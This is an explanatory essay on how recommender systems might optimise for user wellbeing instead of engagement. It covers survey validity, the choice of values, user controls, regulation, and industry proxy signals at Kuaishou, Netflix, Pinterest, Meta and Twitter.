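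A score of 10 is the usual threshold for suspecting depression, but it is not a diagnosis. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that compared the questionnaire with psychiatric interviews. Judged against the more flexible kind of interview, the threshold correctly identified 88% of people who were depressed and ruled out 86% of those who were not. If 100 of a platform's 1,000 surveyed users were depressed, the threshold would flag 88 of them and 126 users who were not, so most flagged users would not be depressed. A platform would therefore be unwise to treat individual users as ill based on their scores, but it could still compare average scores between two large groups.

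Someone with no symptoms of depression already scores 0 on the PHQ-9, so her score cannot improve even if her life does. The WHO-5 leaves room for improvement among healthy people, who make up most of a general video service's audience. The PHQ-9 is the better choice when a recommender is meant to treat or prevent depression.

### Values before measures

Stray and colleagues argue that designers should decide what a system is for before they choose any of these measures. Following earlier work on design, they define values as whatever a person or group considers important in life. They start from the fact that a ranking formula needs an objective. A news service can remove every false story and still have thousands of true ones to rank. It can't decide which to put first from a list of harms to avoid, so someone has to state what good the service should do.

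Whoever picks the measure answers that question in practice, even if unintentionally. If engineers begin with the data they have, the answer will be whatever the data record. According to the 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues, companies usually begin instead with a problem that staff have noticed, such as clickbait. Staff collect examples, train a classifier to recognise the problem, and lower the ranking of whatever the classifier catches.

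Fixing problems as staff notice them has worked in a number of cases, but it deals with problems one at a time, often after they have spread. Optimizing for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase compulsive use. Staff also tend to notice the problems that they and their friends encounter, and to judge those problems by their own moral views.

The 2022 review gives the example of a news service that wants readers to become more tolerant of political opponents. The team plans to show more varied articles. Before building anything, the team looks for ways this could backfire, since some readers respond to opposing views by hardening their own. Human raters then judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, and the team trains a model to predict their judgements. The team adds this prediction to the ranking, tests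 the new ranking, and limits how far later changes may lower the predicted score. Finally, the team surveys readers to see whether they have become more tolerant.

That last survey distinguishes this method from ordinary practice, because variety in the articles is only a proxy for tolerance. If hostility increased along with variety, a team that had started with tolerance as its goal would know that its strategy had failed, but one that had started with a variety score would report success.

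The example skips the hardest step, however, because it assumes that somebody has already chosen tolerance. Stray and colleagues list 31 values without ranking them, and some conflict. A service that inferred a user's illness from her viewing might direct her to help early, but would intrude on her privacy. The list came from earlier compilations and from consultation with about 40 people at organisations in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and charities, so it reflects specialists' views more than users'. Stray and colleagues identify the lack of an agreed process for choosing between values as an open problem. They show that companies should make the choice openly, but give them little help in making it.

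### Does a wellbeing question measure wellbeing?

A company that chooses wellbeing as its intended outcome still needs a survey question that measures it. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the idea it is meant to capture. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so researchers test a question by comparing the answers with what they would expect if it measured wellbeing and what they would expect if it measured something else.

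Suppose a video app asks users between clips, "How good has your life been lately?" on a scale from 0 to 10. After a change to the ranking, the average answer rises from 6.8 to 7.1. The users' lives may have improved. But the new ranking may instead put a funny clip just before the question, so people answer in a good mood, or the answers may reflect how much users like the app. The company can tell these explanations apart with a few checks.

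| Check | If the question measures wellbeing | If it measures passing mood | If it measures loyalty to the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again two days later | Similar answers | Answers vary a good deal | Similar answers |
| Compare with WHO-5 answers collected on an unrelated website | Strong correlation | Weaker correlation | Weak correlation |
| Compare with "Would you recommend this app?" | Modest correlation | Modest correlation | Strong correlation |
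| Give a random half of users a free month without adverts | Little change | Brief rise at most | Clear rise |
| Follow people who have lost a job | Answers fall and stay low | Answers vary from day to day | Little change |

Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements. As the table shows, reliability isn't enough, because a question about loyalty could be as reliable as a question about wellbeing. Convergent validity is agreement with an accepted measure of the same thing. Discriminant validity requires that the answers not just track something else, such as people's opinion of the app.

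Even a question that passes every check can give misleading results if the company asks the wrong people. Suppose 100 users give an average answer of 6.8, and the ten least happy, who average 4, then delete the app. The average among the remaining 90 is 7.1, though nobody's life has changed. To avoid this error, the company has to survey everyone who was using the app when the test began, including those who have since left.

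The WHO-5 has been through far more of this testing than any company's own question. The trial paper *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* cites a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9. A negative correlation is expected, since people with more depressive symptoms should report less wellbeing. The two questionnaires share about 53% of their variation (the square of −0.73), so they overlap heavily but are not interchangeable.

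The WHO-5 may not cover all of wellbeing. *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations* describes it as a measure of hedonic wellbeing, which means feeling good. Stray and colleagues list it under physical health, citing its items about vigour and sleep, and suggest other scales for wellbeing. Only the statement about having an interesting daily life comes close to the OECD's third component, a sense of meaning. Because the WHO-5 covers fourteen days, a single funny clip affects it less, but if a recommender raised the score, that would mainly show that people felt and slept better. That would be a considerable achievement, but a company that wants users to lead more meaningful lives needs another measure.

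### Objections and replies

In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (September 2026), legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Many people will object that a company should not decide what is good for them, but keeping engagement as the target does not avoid the problem, because a feed that exploits impatience is manipulative by this definition. Aiming for satisfaction on reflection meets Sunstein's standard more easily, since users judge the result themselves.

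The objection is stronger against wellbeing and health as targets, which can require a company to overrule a user. Stray and colleagues describe a user whose activity suggests she has an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. If research suggests that such videos make people like her worse, it may be right to withhold them despite her request. The review leaves this case open. A company could tell users what its feed is designed to achieve and let them turn that aim off. This would answer most complaints of paternalism, but it wouldn't help here, since the users most at risk might be the most likely to turn it off.

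People also disagree about what a good life is, and a devout family and a nightclub owner may want very different things from a feed. Stray and colleagues (2021) accept that no single definition will do but argue that many values are widely shared. Governments agree on some measures, and the OECD reports that 89% of its member countries now collect data on life satisfaction in their official statistics. This supports the argument less than it appears to, because a government that records its citizens' life satisfaction has not invited companies to raise it.

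A better reply is to involve the people affected. In one project that both of Stray's papers cite, volunteer drivers, food donors, recipients and staff of a charity helped build the system that matched donations to recipients. The researchers modelled each person's preferences and combined them by a vote. They reported that the new system distributed food better and that people thought it fairer. However, someone must still decide who votes and on what, and a global platform has far more factions than a food charity.

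Researchers can estimate a feed's effect on wellbeing by randomly assigning users to different rankings and comparing the groups. Observational studies are harder to interpret, because heavy users of social media might be depressed because of it, or might use it more because they are depressed. A randomized experiment gives only an average effect, so it can't show how a feed affected a particular person.

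Changes to ranking probably have small effects on well-being, so studies need large groups to detect them. One longitudinal study that Stray and colleagues cite linked Facebook use to a fall in self-reported mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. By the usual formula, a researcher would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5%. If WHO-5 scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect would average 1 point, a tenth of what clinicians consider relevant for an individual. Most university teams would find it hard to recruit that many people, though a platform with a billion users could do it easily. Participants would also have to stay in the study long enough to adapt fully to a new recommender, which may take three to six months.

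Effects on society are harder to determine because they depend on where people live. When researchers paid Americans to leave social media for several weeks, the participants' views on political issues became slightly less polarised. When researchers tried to repeat the finding in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off for two weeks became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The effect depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline social lives were, perhaps because some met members of other groups mainly online. A company should therefore not assume that a change that reduces hostility in one country will do so in another.

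Surveys have their own errors. Wording changes answers, people give replies that make them look good, and some click through without reading. Behavioural measures also contain errors. Older people may read more slowly, for example, so a system that relies on viewing time can overestimate their interest. A randomised comparison removes some of the bias in surveys. If everyone exaggerates their happiness by 5 points, both groups' averages rise by 5 and the difference stays the same. Randomisation doesn't remove the bias that arises when the new feed changes who answers or teaches people what the company would like to hear.

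Companies also have financial reasons to pursue engagement. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds* that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. They quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Demoting such posts therefore reduces engagement.

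The usual reply is that satisfied users stay longer, and the long tests at YouTube and Facebook described earlier partly support this. In both, the ranking that gave quality more weight looked worse at first and better later. But retention also depends on habit and on the available alternatives, so better outcomes and profit will sometimes conflict. When they do, arguments about long-term interest won't persuade a board, and somebody outside the company would have to change its incentives.

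### Letting users state what they want

A company could avoid much of this dispute by asking users to set the objective themselves. Meta announced such tools for Facebook in October 2026. In a space called "Your algorithm", users add and manage topics for their feed and short videos. When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask why, and they can reply in their own words. Meta says recommendations adjust within the same session.

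*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, describes the engineering of a system that runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests as short phrases, such as "Reality TV". The system checks each phrase against the user's history, discards those with too few supporting events, and shows the user some of the rest. She can delete "Reality TV" and add "Painting", and her edits override anything the model infers later. The system then searches for painting videos, raises their scores, and may reserve a few top positions for them. It also tracks how many she has seen, so that one request doesn't fill her feed.

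Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to rate 7,261 of these displayed interests, and the users judged about 88.5% of them accurate.

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Had viewed such content without personal interest | 41% |
| Interest was only passing | 29% |
| Had no personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

In the largest group of rejections, users said they had watched the content but did not want the system to treat it as an interest, which shows the gap between behaviour and preference. Most displayed interests were right, so viewing is a fair guide to the topics users like. The 88.5% figure may slightly overstate the accuracy of the system's inferences, though, because users rated only the interests that had passed its filters.

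The edits change which videos users receive. On the day users declared new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. In a randomised test that removed parts of the system one after another, the full set of mechanisms added 33.5 percentage points to a similar measure.

Users who had declared interests liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched those interests and 9.90% of the others, but they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of videos may differ in other ways. The result is still a problem for a company that judges its rankings by viewing time, because the videos people asked for score lower on that measure.

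Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that a settings page is not enough because people's goals change, their clicks keep pulling the feed away from what they requested, and they forget the page exists. Stray and colleagues report that no more than a few percent of users ever use most recommender controls. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reflect while they scroll. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest a preference to avoid such clips. It also asks her about borderline videos and later summarises what she has been watching. It changes the feed by simulating viewing behaviour that YouTube's algorithm will learn from, and by inserting and removing videos directly.

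Barua and colleagues tested it for ten days with 15 people, some of whom had a version without the prompts.

| Measure | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on wanted videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Ease-of-use score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

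Fifteen people are too few to give much confidence in the exact figures, but the difference in refinements is large enough to be good evidence that people rarely revise their preferences without a reminder. Part of the improvement in the feed came from automation, since people with the other version had to start the simulation themselves and seldom did.

Choosing a topic doesn't let a user choose an outcome, because posts on the same topic can have different effects. Stray and colleagues point out that a post about football might help someone organise an evening with friends, or might just report the scores. Both match the topic, but only the first does much for a lonely fan. Likewise, a user who asks for "fitness" because she hopes to become healthier may receive a stream of perfect bodies that makes her miserable. Her request changes which videos are considered, but the company's value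 function still determines which are shown. If that function rewards viewing time, she gets the fitness videos that keep her watching longest.

A user could in principle request an outcome in free text, such as "show me things that leave me calmer". The system would then have to predict how a video will affect her, which requires evidence about how earlier videos affected her. CLEAR's scorer estimates whether an item matches an interest, so a request for calm might well return videos about meditation, whether or not they calm her. Compass comes closer to an intended outcome because it prompts people to consider what they want from their time, but the preferences it records still describe kinds of content.

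User controls are still worth having. They suit complaints about topics, such as the one from a 17-year-old in the Harvard Gazette article whose feed showed proms every time she refreshed it. They also give a company information it couldn't get from viewing data alone. But most people will keep the default, and someone has to choose its objective. In the same article, the education researcher Emily Weinstein argues that young people can't be solely responsible for resisting designs that exploit their vulnerabilities.

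### What outsiders ask for and what the law requires

*Better Feeds* is mainly about defaults and incentives. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, assembled the 16 authors, including Jonathan Stray, from universities, civil society and former industry staff. They want companies to optimise for long-term value to users. They reject the idea that lawmakers must choose between today's feeds and chronological ones, since chronological feeds reward whoever posts most often. Their guidance is for both designers and lawmakers.

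Their core demands, written with American law in mind, fall under three headings.

| Heading | What platforms should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish the data and weights behind their rankings, their measures of long-term user value, and the measures by which they judge product teams |
| Choices and defaults | Offer at least one recommender optimised for long-term value, honour users' stated preferences, and give minors a long-term-value recommender by default |
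| Long-term tests | Run holdout experiments of 12 months or more at all times, publish the aggregate results, and submit them to an independent audit |

If a platform knows too little about what has long-term value for minors, it should give them a non-personalised feed. For countries outside the United States, Moehring and colleagues also ask platforms to optimise everyone's default feed for long-term value, publish samples of widely seen content, and measure and disclose harms to groups at particular risk.

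Publishing the measures used to judge product teams may be the most useful of these demands. X has published ranking weights, but these don't show what its managers reward. A team whose bonuses depend on viewing time will find ways to increase it under almost any formula. But platforms would choose their own measure of long-term value. A company could comply by naming retention, even though users may keep returning to a service that has become worse for them. Publication would at least let outsiders see and criticise that choice.

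The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, comes closer than any other law in force to requiring an assessment of wellbeing. Article 34 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems. The listed risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes a narrower duty on services that children are likely to use, which must assess the risk that certain kinds of content will harm children physically or psychologically.

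Neither act specifies a questionnaire or requires platforms to rank by wellbeing. While the European act was still a draft, Stray and colleagues noted that such assessments consider only possible harms. A feed that wastes people's time without making them ill could therefore pass.

American states have mostly taken another approach. Legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to *Better Feeds*. More than a dozen became law, and opponents have challenged many of those in court. Many of the bills restrict ranking algorithms or personalisation. Australia has proposed letting users opt out of algorithms. An opt-out helps people who prefer a feed without ranking, but it doesn't change the objective for everyone who keeps the ranked one.

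## Turning an intended outcome into a signal a system can learn from

A company that has chosen an outcome still has to give its ranking formula a number for every item. Suppose a video service wants to raise its users' WHO-5 well-being scores. One user watches 100 videos a day and fills in the questionnaire once a fortnight, so each new score follows 1,400 videos and doesn't show which of them helped or harmed her. Her job and health also affect the score. Over the same fortnight, the service records how long she watched each of the 1,400 videos, within seconds of her watching it.

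Data on the intended outcome is rare, late and noisy, while engagement data is abundant. Even answers to a simple question about the service as a whole can be noisy. An internal Facebook document from 2020, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, described measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Engineers therefore look for a signal that is more plentiful than the outcome and more closely related to it than clicks are. They can ask users about individual items and predict their answers, score items for quality, reward early behaviour that predicts a later result, or use one trusted signal to interpret the others.

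### Predicting the answers to survey questions

An item-level survey asks a user about one item, such as whether a video was worth her time. The service shows the question after a small sample of views, and engineers train a model on the answers. The model uses much the same inputs as one that predicts clicks, including the user's history, facts about the item, and how people have engaged with it. It predicts how a given user would answer the question about any item, including one she has not seen. Engineers then add this prediction to the value function with its own weight.

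After it moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, YouTube asked viewers what they thought of particular videos and trained a model to predict how all viewers would answer. A 2019 paper described how YouTube used those predictions in its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise were already using such surveys.

A small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments, so engagement data over-represent them. Surveying a random sample of views also reaches quieter users, though only those willing to answer.

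The predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. They can still be useful because a ranking system chooses from many candidates. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves and the service picks the highest prediction out of 100, that item's prediction will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its actual answer will be about 0.5 standard deviations above average, a fifth of what a perfect predictor would achieve. Most of that item's apparent lead is prediction error, which harder optimisation can exploit.

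Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so a company may have to collect extra answers on subjects where its model is weak.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants often saw different results from "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube dealt with this by using a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between.

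A company can even choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. Used that way, a survey makes the company's judgement look like its users'. Users may still agree with the company. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

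### Kuaishou's satisfaction question

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one such system, EASQ, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Once a user has watched seven seconds or half of a video, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen while the video plays. The user can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain.

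Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it less than 2% of the time. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers, some of which are "Uncertain". The same views produce a million viewing times, so the answers would have almost no influence on a single model trained on both in the usual way.

The seven-second rule ensures that people have seen enough of a video to judge it, but it also means the survey misses some of the worst recommendations, such as a one-minute video that everybody abandons after three seconds.

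Li and colleagues compared users' answers with their behaviour. Users engaged less than usual with videos they called dissatisfying and more than usual with those they called satisfying. This suggests that they were not answering at random, but it is weaker evidence that the answers measure satisfaction, because Kuaishou considers these engagement signals unreliable.

EASQ keeps the two kinds of data apart inside one network. The main part of the network multiplies a list of facts about the user and the video, x, by a large matrix of weights, W₀. Beside it is a small add-on of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which engineers developed for adjusting language models cheaply:

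h = W₀x

h_LoRA = BAx

A and B are thin matrices whose product has the same dimensions as W₀. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. An add-on of rank 8 holds only 16,000, so a small number of answers is more likely to be enough to train it.

The network then divides into two branches, one for behaviour and one for survey answers, which both receive the sum of h and h_LoRA. Errors in the behaviour branch update W₀ but not the add-on, while errors in the survey branch update A and B but not W₀, so each branch can use what the other has learned without overwriting it.

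Both branches learn from pairs of videos, one of which the user preferred. The training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred video − score of other video)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when the preferred video scores much higher than the other. The user's actions determine which video counts as preferred in the behaviour branch, and her answers determine it in the survey branch.

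Kuaishou ranks videos by the behaviour branch's score alone, so the survey's influence has to reach that branch. A third loss does most of this work. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training language models on people's choices between two responses:

L_DPO = −log sigmoid(β × [log(ŷ₊ / ŝ₊) − log(ŷ₋ / ŝ₋)])

ŷ is the behaviour branch's score, ŝ is the survey branch's score, and β is 0.1. The plus and minus signs mark videos that did and did not satisfy the user. Ordinary DPO compares a model with a frozen earlier copy of itself. EASQ uses the survey branch instead of a frozen copy, which would soon be out of date because Kuaishou retrains its model continuously.

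Suppose a user was satisfied with a cooking lesson and dissatisfied with a prank. The behaviour branch scores them 0.5 and 0.6, which is the wrong way round, while the survey branch scores them 0.8 and 0.4. The loss is 0.738. Training reduces it by raising the lesson's score and lowering the prank's, and when the behaviour branch also reaches 0.8 and 0.4 the loss is 0.693. A still wider gap would reduce it further, so this loss never tells the network to stop. The behavioural loss has to hold it back:

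L_total = L_main + λ₁ × L_satis + λ₂ × L_DPO

L_main and L_satis are the losses of the behaviour and survey branches. Li and colleagues found that increasing λ₂ improved ranking up to a point, then made it worse. Engineers no longer have to weigh likes against replies by hand, but they still have to decide how much survey answers should count relative to behaviour.

Kuaishou tested EASQ against its existing ranking for seven days, in two parts of its service, on 5.1% of traffic.

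| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The results are good evidence that fewer than 100 answers per million views can influence a very large system. But all the measures improved together, so the test doesn't show what EASQ does when satisfaction and watch time conflict. The new ranking was also trained and evaluated with the same survey, and a week is too short to reveal the kind of reversal that YouTube and Facebook saw over months and years.

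### Quality scores

A quality score applies to an item for every viewer, whereas a survey answer covers only one person and one video, so the rarity of labels becomes much less of a problem. Paid raters score some items, and classifiers trained on raters' labels score the rest. Other scores come from fixed rules about an item's origin. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere, on the theory that a site popular only on Facebook is probably exploiting its feed.

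Engineers can also use engagement to score quality if they look at who engages. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that content engaging a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than content engaging a uniform one.

A quality score is available as soon as somebody has labelled the item, but only a long experiment can show whether the score predicts a later benefit. The main public evidence comes from the two long tests described earlier, in which YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's quality terms reduced use at first and increased it later. In the Facebook test, the terms against clickbait and "ads farms" mattered most.

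The weight on a quality score therefore has to come from a test lasting months or years, or from someone's decision that clickbait is bad regardless of the test's outcome. Both late results also concern how much people used the service. They show that clickbait eventually drives people away, which is a good commercial reason to demote it, but nobody asked those users whether they were better off.

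Ordinary data from a ranked feed can't replace the experiment. Suppose quality and predicted engagement are unrelated among all posts, and the feed shows any post that scores highly on either. Low-quality posts will then appear only if their predicted engagement is high, while high-quality posts can appear whatever their predicted engagement, so the two will be negatively correlated among the posts users see. Workshop participants believed that quality and engagement often do conflict, but the size of the conflict is hard to estimate from what people were shown.

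A score that ignores the viewer will also be wrong for some viewers. A rater may give a low score to a celebrity gossip video that a tired nurse wants to watch after a shift. Quality scores work best for faults that almost nobody wants, such as a headline that misrepresents the article.

### Rewards for coming back

Another approach is to start with a long-term outcome and search past data for earlier behaviour that predicts it. This outcome could be wellbeing, but companies nearly always use retention, which they often call satisfaction or value.

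*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranking system built on a large language model, and *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Kuaishou's search results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a family of rewards for long-term engagement at Pinterest, where people browse and save images. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey question developed at Meta to provide a signal that a system can learn from.

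| System | Stated aim | What the signal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GenRec (Netflix) | Long-term member satisfaction | Viewing that past data link to returning, exploring the catalogue and sustained use |
| SaFRO (Kuaishou search) | User satisfaction | Not rewording a search, searching again soon, coming back the next day |
| Downstream rewards (Pinterest) | Long-term user value | Saves, downloads and further browsing after a recommendation, and engagement with new interests |
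| Retentive Relevance (Meta) | Long-term user value | Saying that one is likely to return for similar posts |

SaFRO makes the definition explicit in a formula:

satisfaction = (1 − R) × [α × exp(−g / T) + (1 − α) × D]

R is 1 if the user rewords her search after seeing the results and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if she comes back the next day. The quantity g is the time until her next search, divided by her typical gap between searches so that the formula doesn't favour heavy users. T sets how quickly the reward fades, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

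For a user whose typical gap is ten hours, with α set to 0.5 and T to 1 for illustration, the formula gives about 0.80 if she searches again after five hours and also comes back the next day. If she instead searches for how to fix a dripping tap, finds a perfect video, fixes the tap and does not open the app for three days, the formula gives almost exactly 0. It would give the same score if the results had been so bad that she had to reword her search.

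Zhou and colleagues support the formula with evidence that users who return reword their searches less and leave shorter gaps. Rewording is a sensible sign of a failed search. The gap and the next-day return measure something else, and although a company may have good reason to want it, a satisfied person may not provide it.

Netflix uses several reward models to estimate how strongly each past viewing predicts later results, then uses these estimates as weights when training its ranking model. If a member continued a series she was already bingeing and also tried her first documentary, the reward models might give the series a weight of 0.5 and the documentary a weight of 2. Failing to predict the documentary would then count four times as much in training as failing to predict the series. Li, Houthooft and colleagues preferred this to full reinforcement learning, in which a system learns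 by trial and error to maximise rewards over time. Reinforcement learning did somewhat better in early trials but was expensive to train.

Other rewards in GenRec promote a balance between films, games and live events for business reasons, so the weights don't reflect only members' interests. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec improved the company's unnamed core metric by 0.006%, which Netflix considers meaningful at its scale. The test compared a whole new ranking system with the old one, so it can't show how much the rewards contributed.

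Pinterest's account is the most informative about how engineers choose proxies. Wang and colleagues selected users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team examined what the users had done on the day between these two periods, using 174 measures of activity that it combined to make about 1,000. Given one user who became more active and one who did not, the model picked out the first about 65% to 70% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

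When users clicked more images than they usually did, they tended to be more active later. But when the team measured clicks per image seen, a higher rate than the user's usual one went with less later activity. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a user normally clicks 3 of the 20 images she sees and one day clicks 10 of 100, her clicks have more than tripled, but her click rate has fallen from 15% to 10%. Light engagement with many subjects showed the same reversal. Saves and long chains of exploration from one image to related ones went with more later activity under both methods.

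The main reward therefore credits a recommendation with what the user does after it, and gives later actions less credit:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action and γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.9 and the user saves the next image and downloads the third, each worth 1, the reward is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A separate penalty applies when a user opens an image, leaves almost at once and does nothing useful afterwards.

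The first version of that penalty treated any visit to an image of under one second as a bad sign, which proved a poor proxy for some users. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among users outside the core group. A team that had looked only at the average, or only for a fortnight, might have kept this version. Users outside the core group often saved or clicked after looking for only half a second, so the rule was penalising some images they liked. When the threshold for them was cut to half a second, a month-long test showed positive trends in both groups and a 0.16% rise in "successful sessions", meaning visits with at least one action such as a save or search.

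Wang and colleagues justify the rewards by arguing that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster return. They acknowledge that their data for this are observational, and devoted users would both browse longer and come back sooner anyway. Their experiments are more convincing, since rewarding deeper sessions raised weekly active users by about 0.1%. Neither kind of evidence distinguishes long sessions that people value from those they merely fail to end. Saves and downloads help a little with this, because they are usually deliberate.

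Another Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), uses how often people return to content they saved as a signal. These revisits are more common than some other informative actions, and ranking for them improved retention in an experiment on 24 million users. Returning to a saved recipe is probably a better sign of usefulness than opening the app, because the user has something specific in mind.

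Meta's Retentive Relevance instead asks people, after a recommended video, how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question can appear after any video, including one the user skipped, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's data. Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and asked comparable samples two other questions.

They then tested whether each answer helped predict if the user would come back the next day. Their model already included the user's activity over the past 28 days.

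| Information in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus how well the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |

The third row casts doubt on treating retention as a measure of satisfaction. Knowing whether people found a video worth their time did not improve predictions of whether they would come back the next day. One video may be too small a part of a person's experience to matter, and several platforms have found that at least one of their own survey models does correlate with long-term retention. But on this evidence, a system trained to predict return will not necessarily favour videos that people consider worth their time.

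Habit may also explain some of the new question's success. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after a dull video. Knowing their past activity reduces this problem but may not remove it.

To use the answers, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model that estimates the probability p of a positive answer. They add a fixed bonus to a video's score if p is above 0.76, subtract a penalty that grows as p falls below 0.38, and otherwise leave the score unchanged. Leaving aside neutral answers, about 80% of the videos promoted at these thresholds would get a positive answer and about 60% of those demoted would get a negative one, so roughly four in ten demotions are mistakes.

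In a 14-day experiment, visits per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Taps on "Not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%. The fall in complaints is more impressive because it is larger, more certain, and harder to explain by habit.

The 2025 preprint *Retentive Relevance* criticised engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published abstract refers instead to whether a recommendation "supports future return to the platform", and Bakhshi and colleagues state that their results do not establish longer-term effects on users. The new wording describes what they measured, but the title still refers to "Long-Term User Value".

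### Using one trusted signal to interpret the rest

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) offers a way to use all the engagement data without assuming that engagement is good. It treats value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she does not. The score to maximise is P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that she values the item given everything she did with it.

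Nobody observes V, so the model gives it meaning through an anchor, A, which is an action whose relation to value the designer is willing to state in advance. Milli and colleagues worked with Twitter's notifications about tweets, which users could reject by clicking "See less often". They assumed that users never click this on a notification they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. The model needs three more assumptions, in which B stands for all the other behaviours and Pa for those that directly affect whether a user takes action A.

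| Assumption | Formal statement | Meaning for notifications |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor is informative | P(A = 1 \| B, V = 1) ≠ P(A = 1 \| B, V = 0) | Whatever else users did, they reject valued and unvalued notifications at different rates |
| The anchor has no effects | A has no arrows leading out of it in the diagram of causes | Rejecting a notification does not lead to a reply or a retweet |
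| The anchor is decisive | P(V = 1 \| A = 1, Pa) = P(V = 1 \| A = 1) | Once a user has rejected a notification, it no longer matters whether she opened it first |

The calculation starts from the fact that each observed combination of actions mixes valued and unvalued cases:

P(A, B) = P(B, V = 0) × P(A | B, V = 0) + P(B, V = 1) × P(A | B, V = 1)

With this anchor, all the rejections come from unvalued notifications. For any pattern of behaviour b that includes the actions in Pa, the equation can therefore be rearranged as:

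P(V = 1 | b) = 1 − P(A = 1 | b) / P(A = 1 | V = 0, Pa)

The top of the fraction is the rejection rate among notifications with that pattern, which comes from Twitter's logs. Milli and colleagues had to estimate the bottom, the rejection rate among unvalued notifications. They compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

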